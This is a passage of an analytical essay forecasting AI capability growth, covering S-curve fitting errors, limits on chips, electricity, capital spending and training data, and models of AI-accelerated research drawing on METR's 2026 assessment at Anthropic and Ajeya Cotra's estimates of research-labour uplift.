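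Extrapolating technological progress by date works about as well as extrapolating it by effort, measured as cumulative production. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested Wright's law, under which a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. Across 51 products and technologies, Wright's law and a simple time trend had similar errors, because cumulative production usually grows exponentially too. While that holds, we can't tell from the record whether time or production drives progress. If companies stopped expanding their use of computing power, effort would no longer grow in step with time, and the two methods would give different forecasts for AI.

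### Calling the top too early

Some forecasters make the opposite error and expect a trend to level off long before it does. Astral Codex Ten gives two well-known examples. The International Energy Agency's annual outlooks repeatedly showed the growth of solar power levelling off, but each year solar kept growing. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would soon level off, but the declines continued. South Korea's rate may have levelled off last year, but Colombia's and Chile's are still falling.

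The agency describes its outlooks as scenarios based on stated policies rather than forecasts, which is a partial defence. The examples are also hand-picked, so they show that the error happens but not how often. Predictions of a peak are sometimes right. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US oil production would peak around 1970. It did, and then stayed below that level for more than forty years. His forecast of a global peak between 1985 and 2000 was wrong.

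The best-known case in AI is the Wharton forecast of early 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026). It fitted a logistic curve, the standard S-shape, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Growth on the fitted curve stopped accelerating on 6 June 2025, so the rapid phase appeared to be over already.

The curve Ge and colleagues fitted depended on how they measured error. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts the same for an early model as for a recent one. Ge and colleagues used the horizon itself, so an error of half an hour on the newest model outweighs any error on GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds. A handful of recent models therefore largely determined their curve. Its average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the exponential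 was fitted to minimise error in the logarithm. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curve only on the data used to fit it. They say they meant to show a plausible alternative rather than make a firm forecast.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the bend. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted bend with a horizon of about 3 hours, so the implied ceiling was at most about 6 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released the month the paper appeared, was 12 hours. That estimate alone could not refute the curve, because its confidence interval extended down to 5 hours. But in May METR estimated a horizon of 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, which makes the simple curve very hard to defend.

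The paper's other model has fared better, mainly because it has hardly been tested. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic abilities of language models, which bends in November 2024, and one for reasoning, which bends in June 2026. Its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flatten, so AI models released before then could not show which is right. The plateau would also come at horizons that METR's tasks can barely measure. The conference version, *Position*, has a more confident title, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", but its stated aim is still to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

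People involved in measuring AI capabilities have also forecast too little progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* is by a METR researcher who made predictions for all of 2026 on 14 January. By February, the ones about software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

### Why an early fit cannot find the ceiling

The logistic curve follows the equation y′ = k(1 − y/L)y, where y is the current level, y′ its growth, k the initial growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. If y is 1, the growth rate is 95% of k with a ceiling of 20 and 99.9% of k with a ceiling of 1,000. Raising the ceiling fiftyfold therefore changes today's growth by about 5%, a difference that noise in METR's estimates could easily hide.

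*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that some S-curves are perfectly exponential until they reach half their ceiling, so even unlimited, error-free data from before that point would not show where that ceiling is. Fitting a logistic curve to such data still produces a ceiling, but the number comes from the choice of curve. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes another common S-curve, the Gompertz, which bends at about 37% of its ceiling rather than at half, as the logistic does. If both curves bend at the same level, the Gompertz ceiling is more than a third higher.

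The fitted bend also tends to fall near the date of the forecast. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted the curve as cases came in. The estimated bend kept moving forward with the forecast date until the real bend arrived. This happens because a slight dip in the latest data looks like the start of a slowdown, and there are no later data to correct it. Sandberg and colleagues also describe a July 2020 paper that predicted a peak in COVID-19 cases that October and 14.12 million infections in total. By September 2021, the total was at least ten times as high.

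Standard methods of fitting S-curves also usually underestimate the ceiling, sometimes even after 30% of the curve is visible (Wagenvoort 2026, *A brief exploration of S-curves*). This bias would explain much of the tendency to call the top too early, even if forecasters were unprejudiced.

Forecasters can do better by using data from other technologies. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) compares the histories of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and finds that their S-curves had very similar shapes. Central forecasts based on that shared shape were typically within a factor of two, even when a technology had reached only 5% of its final use. The uncertainty for a single technology can still be large. For solar power in 2050, the 90% interval runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year. The method also forecasts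 how widely people will use a technology, and there is no comparable set of finished curves for AI capability.

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four kinds of growth to METR's AI results and found that all four matched the past about equally well. Steady exponential growth reached a one-month time horizon in September 2028, and one of the accelerating versions reached it in November 2027. The version with a ceiling almost never reached it. The Wharton paper was therefore right that a plateau is consistent with the data, but the data didn't justify putting the curve's bend in June 2025.

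### Stacked curves and new inventions

Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that the trend will last. Long exponential trends often consist of successive S-curves, as with the successive types of aircraft engine, and each new curve needs an invention. Ge and colleagues prove that multiplying several S-curves gives growth that looks exponential at first, weakens after each bend and flattens after the last. On this view, extrapolating METR's trend assumes that researchers will keep making breakthroughs as large as reasoning, which nobody can schedule. Such breakthroughs sometimes stop, as they did with nails, which became about 90% cheaper over a century and a half of successive inventions before their price stopped falling in the middle of the twentieth century.

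*New Paradigms Won't Save You* replies that the search for new methods would speed up if the present ones stalled. Companies have little reason to try an untested design while making models larger still improves them. If those gains stopped, companies would spend a few months testing proposals they already have, and they would have enough computing power to quickly scale up any that worked. This is plausible, but it assumes that a good proposal already exists. During the earlier AI winters, researchers had neural networks, the idea that eventually succeeded, but lacked the computing power and data to make them work well.

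No one can predict when the next major advance in AI will come, but the frequency of past advances gives a rough estimate of its probability. The essay lists six landmarks: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. Three of them fall in the past nine years or so. If such advances arrive at random about once every three years, the chance that none arrives in the next three is 37%. At the average rate since the mid-1950s, about one every twelve years, it is 78%. The recent rate may be inflated, because minor advances look like landmarks when they are new, but a faster rate is plausible because far more people now work in the field. Even a three-year gap would end the era only if existing methods stopped improving in the meantime, which depends largely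 on how much more computing power companies can give them.

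## How long chips, power, money and data can keep growing

Companies can keep enlarging AI systems only while they can get enough chips, electricity and money. These supplies are easier to forecast than inventions, because factories and power stations take years to build and their owners usually announce them in advance.

A simple model treats progress as the product of two inputs:

effective compute = computing power × efficiency

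Effective compute is computing power multiplied by efficiency, which is how much a training method gets out of each calculation. Capability tends to rise by a similar amount each time effective compute grows tenfold, so steady progress needs exponential growth in computing power, efficiency or both. Computing power depends on chips, electricity and money, while efficiency depends on researchers, data and experiments.

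Much of the recent growth has come from AI taking a larger share of something that grows slowly, such as the output of chip factories. A share can't exceed 100%, so a forecaster can estimate when this kind of growth must end.

| Input | Growth per year | Recent level | Nearest limit | When the trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for the largest training run | 5× | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | Runs of more than nine months don't pay | About 2027 |
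| New AI chips, by computing power | 2.5× | Half of the most advanced production | Speed of building new factories | About 2028 |
| Power at the largest site | 2.3× | 1.1 gigawatts | 5 to 10 gigawatts at one site | 2028 |
| Capital spending by four firms | 1.8× | $725 billion | Cash flow, then total US investment | 2026, then 2030 |
| Text for the largest run | 2.2× | Up to 400 trillion tokens | Five passes over the public web | 2028 to 2030 |
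| Staff at OpenAI | 1.8× | 3,000 (2025) | Number of able researchers | Early 2030s |

### Computing power and chips

The computing power used to train a frontier language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Part of this growth came from longer runs. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year and will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Rather than train for longer than nine months, a company does better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. In a 2025 podcast, Epoch AI researchers estimated that without longer runs, training compute would grow only 2.5- to 3-fold a year.

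Frontier companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Anthropic's spending on compute is now growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5 times a year. If the three companies' compute quadrupled every year and the world's grew 2.5 times, their share would rise from 25% in 2025 to 64% in 2027 and reach 100% in 2028, after which their compute could grow no faster than the world's.

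The total is already growing more slowly than it did. New capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

In 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, Benjamin Todd considers chip production a bigger obstacle than money. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures all the leading AI chips, which already take up about half of its most advanced capacity. If chips improve by 30% a year, increasing computing power 2.5 times a year requires about 1.9 times as many chips each year. Even if TSMC expanded its advanced capacity by 20% a year, AI chips would use all of it by about mid-2028.

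From then on, the supply of AI chips could grow only as fast as new factories are built. These factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of the most advanced ones. Todd reports estimates that even at full capacity, ASML could support only 20% more chips each year from 2029. If chips also improved by 30% a year, computing power would grow by about 50% a year. Memory may also be scarce. It now accounts for nearly two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

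### Electric power

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In spring 2026 the largest site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had about 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If that trend continues, the largest site would reach 5 gigawatts in early 2028 and 10 gigawatts by the end of that year.

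In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* put the likely maximum power for one campus in 2030 at 5 gigawatts. It described getting more than 10 gigawatts from a local grid as unlikely, since all the data centres in Northern Virginia, the largest hub in the United States, might need about that much by then. The later *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months. If its trends continue, the leading machine of June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

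Companies can get around a local power limit by splitting a training run between sites on different grids. Epoch AI estimated that this would give one company access to 2 to 45 gigawatts in 2030. Companies can also generate electricity on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection. But existing plants have little to spare. When Amazon tried to buy 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania data centre, two utilities objected that Amazon would avoid its share of grid costs. New gas or solar plants would take three to five years.

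Companies could afford the electricity even if its price doubled, because it is a small part of the cost of running AI. But Todd estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 if sales continue at the current rate. Another tenfold increase by 2030 would take that to 40%, which would require building a great many new power stations in a short time.

### Capital spending, year by year

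Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% on the year before, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. The next table shows what their investment would be if it kept growing at that rate, or at two slower rates. It assumes US output of $32 trillion in 2026, growing 5% a year including inflation.

| Year | Growth of 77% | Share of US output | Growth of 40% | Share of US output | Growth of 20% | Share of US output |
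|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.73 trillion | 2.3% | $0.73 trillion | 2.3% | $0.73 trillion | 2.3% |
| 2027 | $1.28 trillion | 3.8% | $1.02 trillion | 3.0% | $0.87 trillion | 2.6% |
| 2028 | $2.27 trillion | 6.4% | $1.42 trillion | 4.0% | $1.04 trillion | 3.0% |
| 2029 | $4.02 trillion | 11% | $1.99 trillion | 5.4% | $1.25 trillion | 3.4% |
| 2030 | $7.12 trillion | 18% | $2.79 trillion | 7.2% | $1.50 trillion | 3.9% |
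| 2031 | $12.6 trillion | 31% | $3.90 trillion | 9.5% | $1.80 trillion | 4.4% |
| 2032 | $22.3 trillion | 52% | $5.46 trillion | 13% | $2.16 trillion | 5.0% |

At the peak of the British railway mania in 1847, railway investment was roughly 7% of national output. All private investment in the United States today is around 17% or 18%. If the four firms' investment grew 77% a year, it would approach the railway figure in 2028 and match today's share for all private investment in 2030, so that growth rate is doubtful by 2029 and implausible by 2030. At 40% annual growth, their investment would reach 18% of output in about 2034, and at 20% in about 2041.

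The comparison is rough, because the firms also build abroad and not all of the money goes to AI, but the table also leaves out other large investors such as Oracle and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI used a narrower measure, US investment in data centres, hardware and networks, and found that it was 1.4% of output in early 2026, double its share before the boom.

If spending grew more slowly, computing power would still grow faster than spending, because each dollar buys more of it every year. A 77% rise in spending and a 2.5-fold rise in computing power imply that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing power as the year before. If that continues, spending growth of 40% would still double new computing power each year, and growth of 20% would multiply it by 1.7.

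Companies' cash is a nearer limit on spending than national output. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by the four firms and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Once it does, further growth depends increasingly on lenders and shareholders, and the earlier AI booms ended when sponsors lost patience.

Much therefore depends on revenue. Leading AI companies' revenue had reached $100 billion a year by July (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). If that tripled every year, it would reach $2.7 trillion in mid-2029, well below the $4 trillion the four firms would invest that year at 77% growth. If it kept growing 5.5-fold a year, its pace so far in 2026, it would pass their spending in 2028. In a case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first constraint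 on frontier compute.

### Construction times

Growth might slow before it reaches any of these limits, because bigger projects take longer. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A data centre takes one to two years to build, a very large one or its power plant takes two to three, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Investors prefer to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so each delay also postpones the next investment.

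In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2 times a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035 and reduce average growth to about 1.5 times a year.

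The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI's spending on compute has grown faster than 2.2 times a year, but the schedule for the largest sites has a 15-month gap. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Under plans known in June 2026, the record would be the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in July, and no larger site would follow until October 2027. That site would have the equivalent of 2 million H100s, about half of what the trend implies. The planned record for January 2028 is 3.7 million, compared with about 5.2 million if the trend had continued.

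This is only moderate evidence of a slowdown, because several other sites were due to reach about a million by the end of 2026 and a company can use more than one site. Epoch AI's data also cover less than half of the world's AI compute, and companies can sometimes build quickly, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

### Data, environments and researchers

Language models learn from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An older rule of thumb was to train on 20 tokens per model weight. The post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that newer "sparse" models, which use only a small part of their network for each token, might need 240. A training run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations would then need 400 trillion tokens instead of about 115 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, holds about 240 trillion tokens before low-quality text is removed.

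Companies can reuse the same text about five times with little loss. The amount of text needed grows with the square root of computing power, so five passes over the archive would support a training run of about 3.6 × 10²⁸ operations. Starting from Grok 4, the largest run would reach that size in early 2028 if computing power grows fivefold a year, or in early 2030 if it grows 2.5 times a year. Training on images and video would postpone these dates, while filtering the text would bring them forward.

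The dispute over data in 2026 has mostly been about the tasks on which models practise. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task in a simulated environment, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can generate problems and check the answers. It is harder for work such as running a company, because success can take years to judge and much of the relevant knowledge has never been written down.

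Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* includes two accounts of how data could slow progress. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for frontier labs, says that this work depends on scarce experts and that rushing it produces "slop". Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, imagines every TSMC employee wearing a camera and narrating the job. He expects that even this would take months to yield enough data, and that the first attempt to learn from it would fail. Small delays like these could add several years.

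Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought replies that people learn from far less data than AI does. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, so a much better learning method must be possible. A model that taught itself law, games and drug discovery would probably have found such a method, and would then need little human data to learn other work. AI companies already spend billions a year on outside data and could spend much more, since they spend tens of billions on compute.

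Present methods also have room to improve. *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026) describes many of the environments on sale as remarkably poor, yet leading labs still find them worth buying, so better ones should help for a while. Davidson's argument shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that researchers will soon work out how to achieve it. Until they do, progress could remain fast on checkable tasks and slow down elsewhere. Benchmarks would largely fail to show the slowdown, because most of them consist of checkable tasks.

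Researchers are the remaining input. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, nearly 80% a year. At that rate it would have more than 50,000 by 2030. Not all employees do research, but the number of machine learning papers has also doubled about every two years. Todd expects the workforce to keep growing easily until the end of the decade and its growth to slow in the early 2030s, unless AI can do the researchers' work by then.

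### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, a faster rate than genome sequencing reached at its peak. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by then. That run would be as far beyond GPT-4 in training compute as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2.

Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 27 megawatts of electricity, and the 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to halve the remaining energy use, and training to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would draw about 200 times as much as Llama, or 6 gigawatts.

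| Limit | Largest feasible run in 2030, as of 2024 | Change since |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | Eased: the first gigawatt sites are running |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Tightened: AI uses half of advanced production, and memory dominates costs |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Tightened for text, eased by practice environments |
| Delays inside the computer | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | Untested: known runs are thousands of times smaller |

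Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second, but Todd's more recent account reverses that order. The 2030 figure of 2 × 10²⁹ still looks attainable, because training compute needs to grow only threefold a year from Grok 4 in mid-2025 to reach it by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from 2025, again found that every input could keep growing until then, though it named investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy as credible reasons for a slowdown. This finding is compatible with the estimate about construction times, because companies may not build everything that is feasible.

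### Why slower growth is not a stop

Todd forecasts from these limits that by around 2028 to 2032, either AI will earn enough money and do enough of the research to overcome them, or progress will slow. If only growth in computing power slows, progress that used to take two years would take three to five. If growth in the research workforce slows as well, it would take five to seven.

The effective-compute model gives similar results. Todd estimates that efficiency grows tenfold every two years, or 3.2 times a year. If progress follows the logarithm of effective compute, the current gain of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index would change as follows.

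| Case | Computing power | Efficiency | Time for two years' progress | Index points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present trend | 5× | 3.2× | 2 years | 14 |
| Computing power slows | 1.5× | 3.2× | 3.5 years | 8 |
| Computing power stops growing | 1× | 3.2× | 4.8 years | 6 |
| Both slow | 1.5× | 1.8× | 5.6 years | 5 |

Slower growth in computing power alone would leave progress just above 7 points a year, the threshold below which the era counts as over. If efficiency gains slowed too, the era would end by that test, although systems would still be improving.

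Whether efficiency gains would slow is therefore crucial. Epoch AI and Todd both expect them to, because researchers need computing power to test ideas. However, the amount of work installed chips can do for AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while their raw computing power grew 2.6 times, so companies are still finding large efficiency gains in running their models. Lambert expects companies to capture the easy gains within a few years, then get more over a longer period by designing chips and models together. The middle two rows of the table seem reasonable for the beginning of a slowdown, but too optimistic if it lasts many years.

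In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four paths, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and consider all four plausible. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* states more firmly that capabilities will continue to increase. Limits on inputs mainly support the slowing path. A complete stall by 2030 would require efficiency gains to stop as well, or a shock such as a war over Taiwan that cut off the chip supply.

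### Are the next few years the likeliest?

Todd concludes that transformative AI, meaning AI that could reshape the economy or science, is more likely to arrive in the next few years than in any later period of the same length. Nobody knows how much effective compute it requires. If each tenfold increase is equally likely to be enough, the chance of reaching it in a given year is higher when effective compute is growing faster, and that growth will probably never be faster than it is now.

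Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 10% a year for five years and that both inputs then slow as in the last row of the table. The chance would then fall to about 3.6% a year. The total probability would be 41% over the first five years, and the following twenty years would add another 31%. Todd's rough odds are 40% for transformative AI in the next few years, 30% for a later arrival before 2036 and 30% for everything else, though he says these can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

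The main objection is that a new method could restart rapid growth later. AlexNet needed very little hardware, and whoever finds the successor to deep learning may have millions of chips left over from the present boom. Even if computing power grew by only 50% a year, it would increase nearly sixtyfold in a decade. Todd accepts that fundamental advances arrive every ten years or so, but he expects them to come more slowly when compute and staff grow more slowly. The objection is a good reason to keep a substantial probability on the 2030s and 2040s. It is weaker against the claim about the next few years, because a new method could also arrive then, while more researchers than ever are looking for one and the computing power they have to test it is growing rapidly.

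## How AI-accelerated research changes the estimate

Forecasts based on chips, power and staff assume that human researchers produce efficiency gains at a fairly steady pace. That assumption fails if AI does a growing share of the research, because each better model then helps to produce the next. How much this changes the time left depends on whether each round of improvement adds enough research labour to offset the greater difficulty of the next round.

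### The feedback loop

A company has its best model write code, run experiments and analyse the results alongside its human researchers. With this extra labour, the company finds efficiency gains sooner and uses them to train a better model, which contributes even more labour.

Two things hold the loop back. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. They also need computing power to test their ideas, so ten times the labour on the same chips yields much less than ten times the results. Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a Cobb–Douglas function:

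research output = labour^α × (experiment compute)^(1 − α)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters compared with computing power. If α is ½, a company must quadruple its labour to double its research output with the same chips.

Suppose a company's staff and chips stay fixed. Each doubling of efficiency makes the next one d times as hard, but it also multiplies the company's research output by u, because the better AI does more of the work. Each doubling therefore takes d/u times as long as the last, so doublings speed up if u is greater than d and slow down if u is smaller.

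The table shows an example of a strong loop and a weak loop, both with a first doubling of efficiency that takes a year. In the strong loop, each doubling multiplies labour by 2.25, which multiplies research output by 1.5 when α is ½. In the weak loop, each doubling multiplies labour by 1.56 and output by 1.25.

| Doubling of efficiency | Strong loop (u = 1.5, d = 1.25) | Weak loop (u = 1.25, d = 1.5) |
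|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10 months | 14 months |
| Third | 8 months | 17 months |
| Fourth | 7 months | 21 months |
| Fifth | 6 months | 25 months |
| All five | 43 months | 89 months |

Taken literally, the strong loop would fit infinitely many doublings into 72 months. That is impossible, so at some point u would have to fall or d would have to rise. We can use the model to show that progress would accelerate, but not how far progress would go.

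A weak loop still matters in practice, because companies keep adding chips and staff. Call s = log u / log d the strength of the loop, so that it sustains itself when s is above 1. To keep up a steady pace g, research output has to grow as fast as the difficulty of the research. AI supplies a fraction s of that growth, and new chips and staff supply the rest. If they would support a pace of g₀ on their own, then:

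g(1 − s) = g₀, or g = g₀/(1 − s)

The weak loop in the table has a strength of 0.55, so efficiency gains would eventually settle at 2.2 times their old pace. A company could maintain this faster pace for years without having a self-sustaining loop.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on the size of the speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. The team saw benchmark scores, training data and staff numbers. The Indian Express reports that the scores covered three unreleased models that finished training between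 July and October.

METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

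The 1.9 figure depends heavily on how the scores are analysed. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests the industry figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores understate how good its models were, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The unreleased models also affect the estimate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), an earlier Anthropic document gave a speed-up of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

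In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also matched the data quite well. The distinction matters for forecasts because a jump raises the level only once, while a steeper slope continues to raise it. thezvi concedes that the public models alone could look like a single step at Mythos, but argues that the unreleased ones rule that out. They could both be partly right, since dprkay's version still has a steeper slope after the jump.

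METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes contributed substantially in late 2025. 80,000 Hours adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

The speed-up that Epoch AI found with reasoning models shows why this inference needs support. A new training method can speed up progress for years even if AI does little of the research. METR may have good reasons for ruling this out at Anthropic, but most of them are not public.

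Anthropic could redact anything confidential, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR says that outsiders therefore have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Forecasters outside the company have to decide how far to trust the people who have seen the missing evidence, including some of those building the AI.

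METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. It is not confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more evidence came in. The finding fits the limits on chips and text, most of which would slow growth only from 2027 or 2028.

### Anthropic's threshold and its response

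Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), this threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the factor-of-2 threshold.

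On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The two statements are consistent, but the investor announcement rests largely on a forecast, so it adds little to METR's measurements.

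In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions by saying that explaining the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, and he promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to soon. He said that Anthropic would begin training its next base model in January, at least six weeks late, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check either promise. Even if Anthropic keeps both, the effect on a forecast is small. Anthropic's scores are rising by about 29 points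 a year, on dprkay's reading of the chart, so a complete stop would reduce the gain by about 3 points over six weeks and 1 point over 14 days. The actual reduction would be smaller, because the company can continue its research with older models.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied research labour by much more than two, perhaps by ten.

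In Cotra's reasoning, capability depends on both efficiency and training compute, so if growth in training compute has not sped up, efficiency gains must account for the entire acceleration. Let σ be the share of earlier progress that came from efficiency. To double the rate of overall progress, efficiency must improve 1 + 1/σ times as fast as before, which is 3 times if σ is a half and 2.5 times if it is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency 3.2-fold, σ is 42% and the multiple is 3.4, so her range may be slightly low.

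Cotra next allows for experiments by assuming a Cobb–Douglas function in which labour and experiment compute have equal weight. Doubling research output on the same chips then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times, so her range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9.

Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to add more and more labour to hold the new pace. The acceleration has lasted several months, so the labour needed today must be above the 4 to 9 needed at the start. She suggests about 10 and calls the number very uncertain.

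For example, a company that wants efficiency gains to come 2.5 times as fast as before needs 6.25 times the labour at first. If efficiency used to grow 3.2-fold a year, the faster pace produces about one and a quarter extra doublings in six months. If each doubling makes the next 25% harder, keeping up that pace takes 11 times the original labour after six months and 19 times after a year.

The result depends most on the size of the speed-up and the weight of labour. The next table leaves out the third step. It assumes that efficiency used to account for half of progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

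| Speed-up of overall progress | Speed-up of efficiency gains | Labour needed, α = 0.7 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2 times | 2.6 times | 5 times |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.8 | 2.3 times | 3.2 times | 7 times |
| 2 | 3 | 5 times | 9 times | 39 times |
| 3 | 5 | 10 times | 25 times | Over 200 times |

If AI caused only 80% of a doubling, the 9 would fall to about 7. Values such as 39 or 200 are hard to believe, so a labour weight as low as 0.3 would make it more likely that AI had not doubled progress at all. The function could also have the wrong form. If researchers can't replace missing experiments with more thought, even unlimited labour might fail to double output. Or Cotra's calculation could overstate the extra labour needed, because a company whose AI picks better experiments gets more from the same chips.

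Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. This differs from having ten times as many staff, because big teams waste much of their time on coordination. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the safety organisation Redwood Research, calls the same quantity "serial labor acceleration". By its definition, the speed-up is fourfold if the company would be equally happy keeping its AI or having no AI but staff who did four hours of work in every hour.

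### Do other measures support it?

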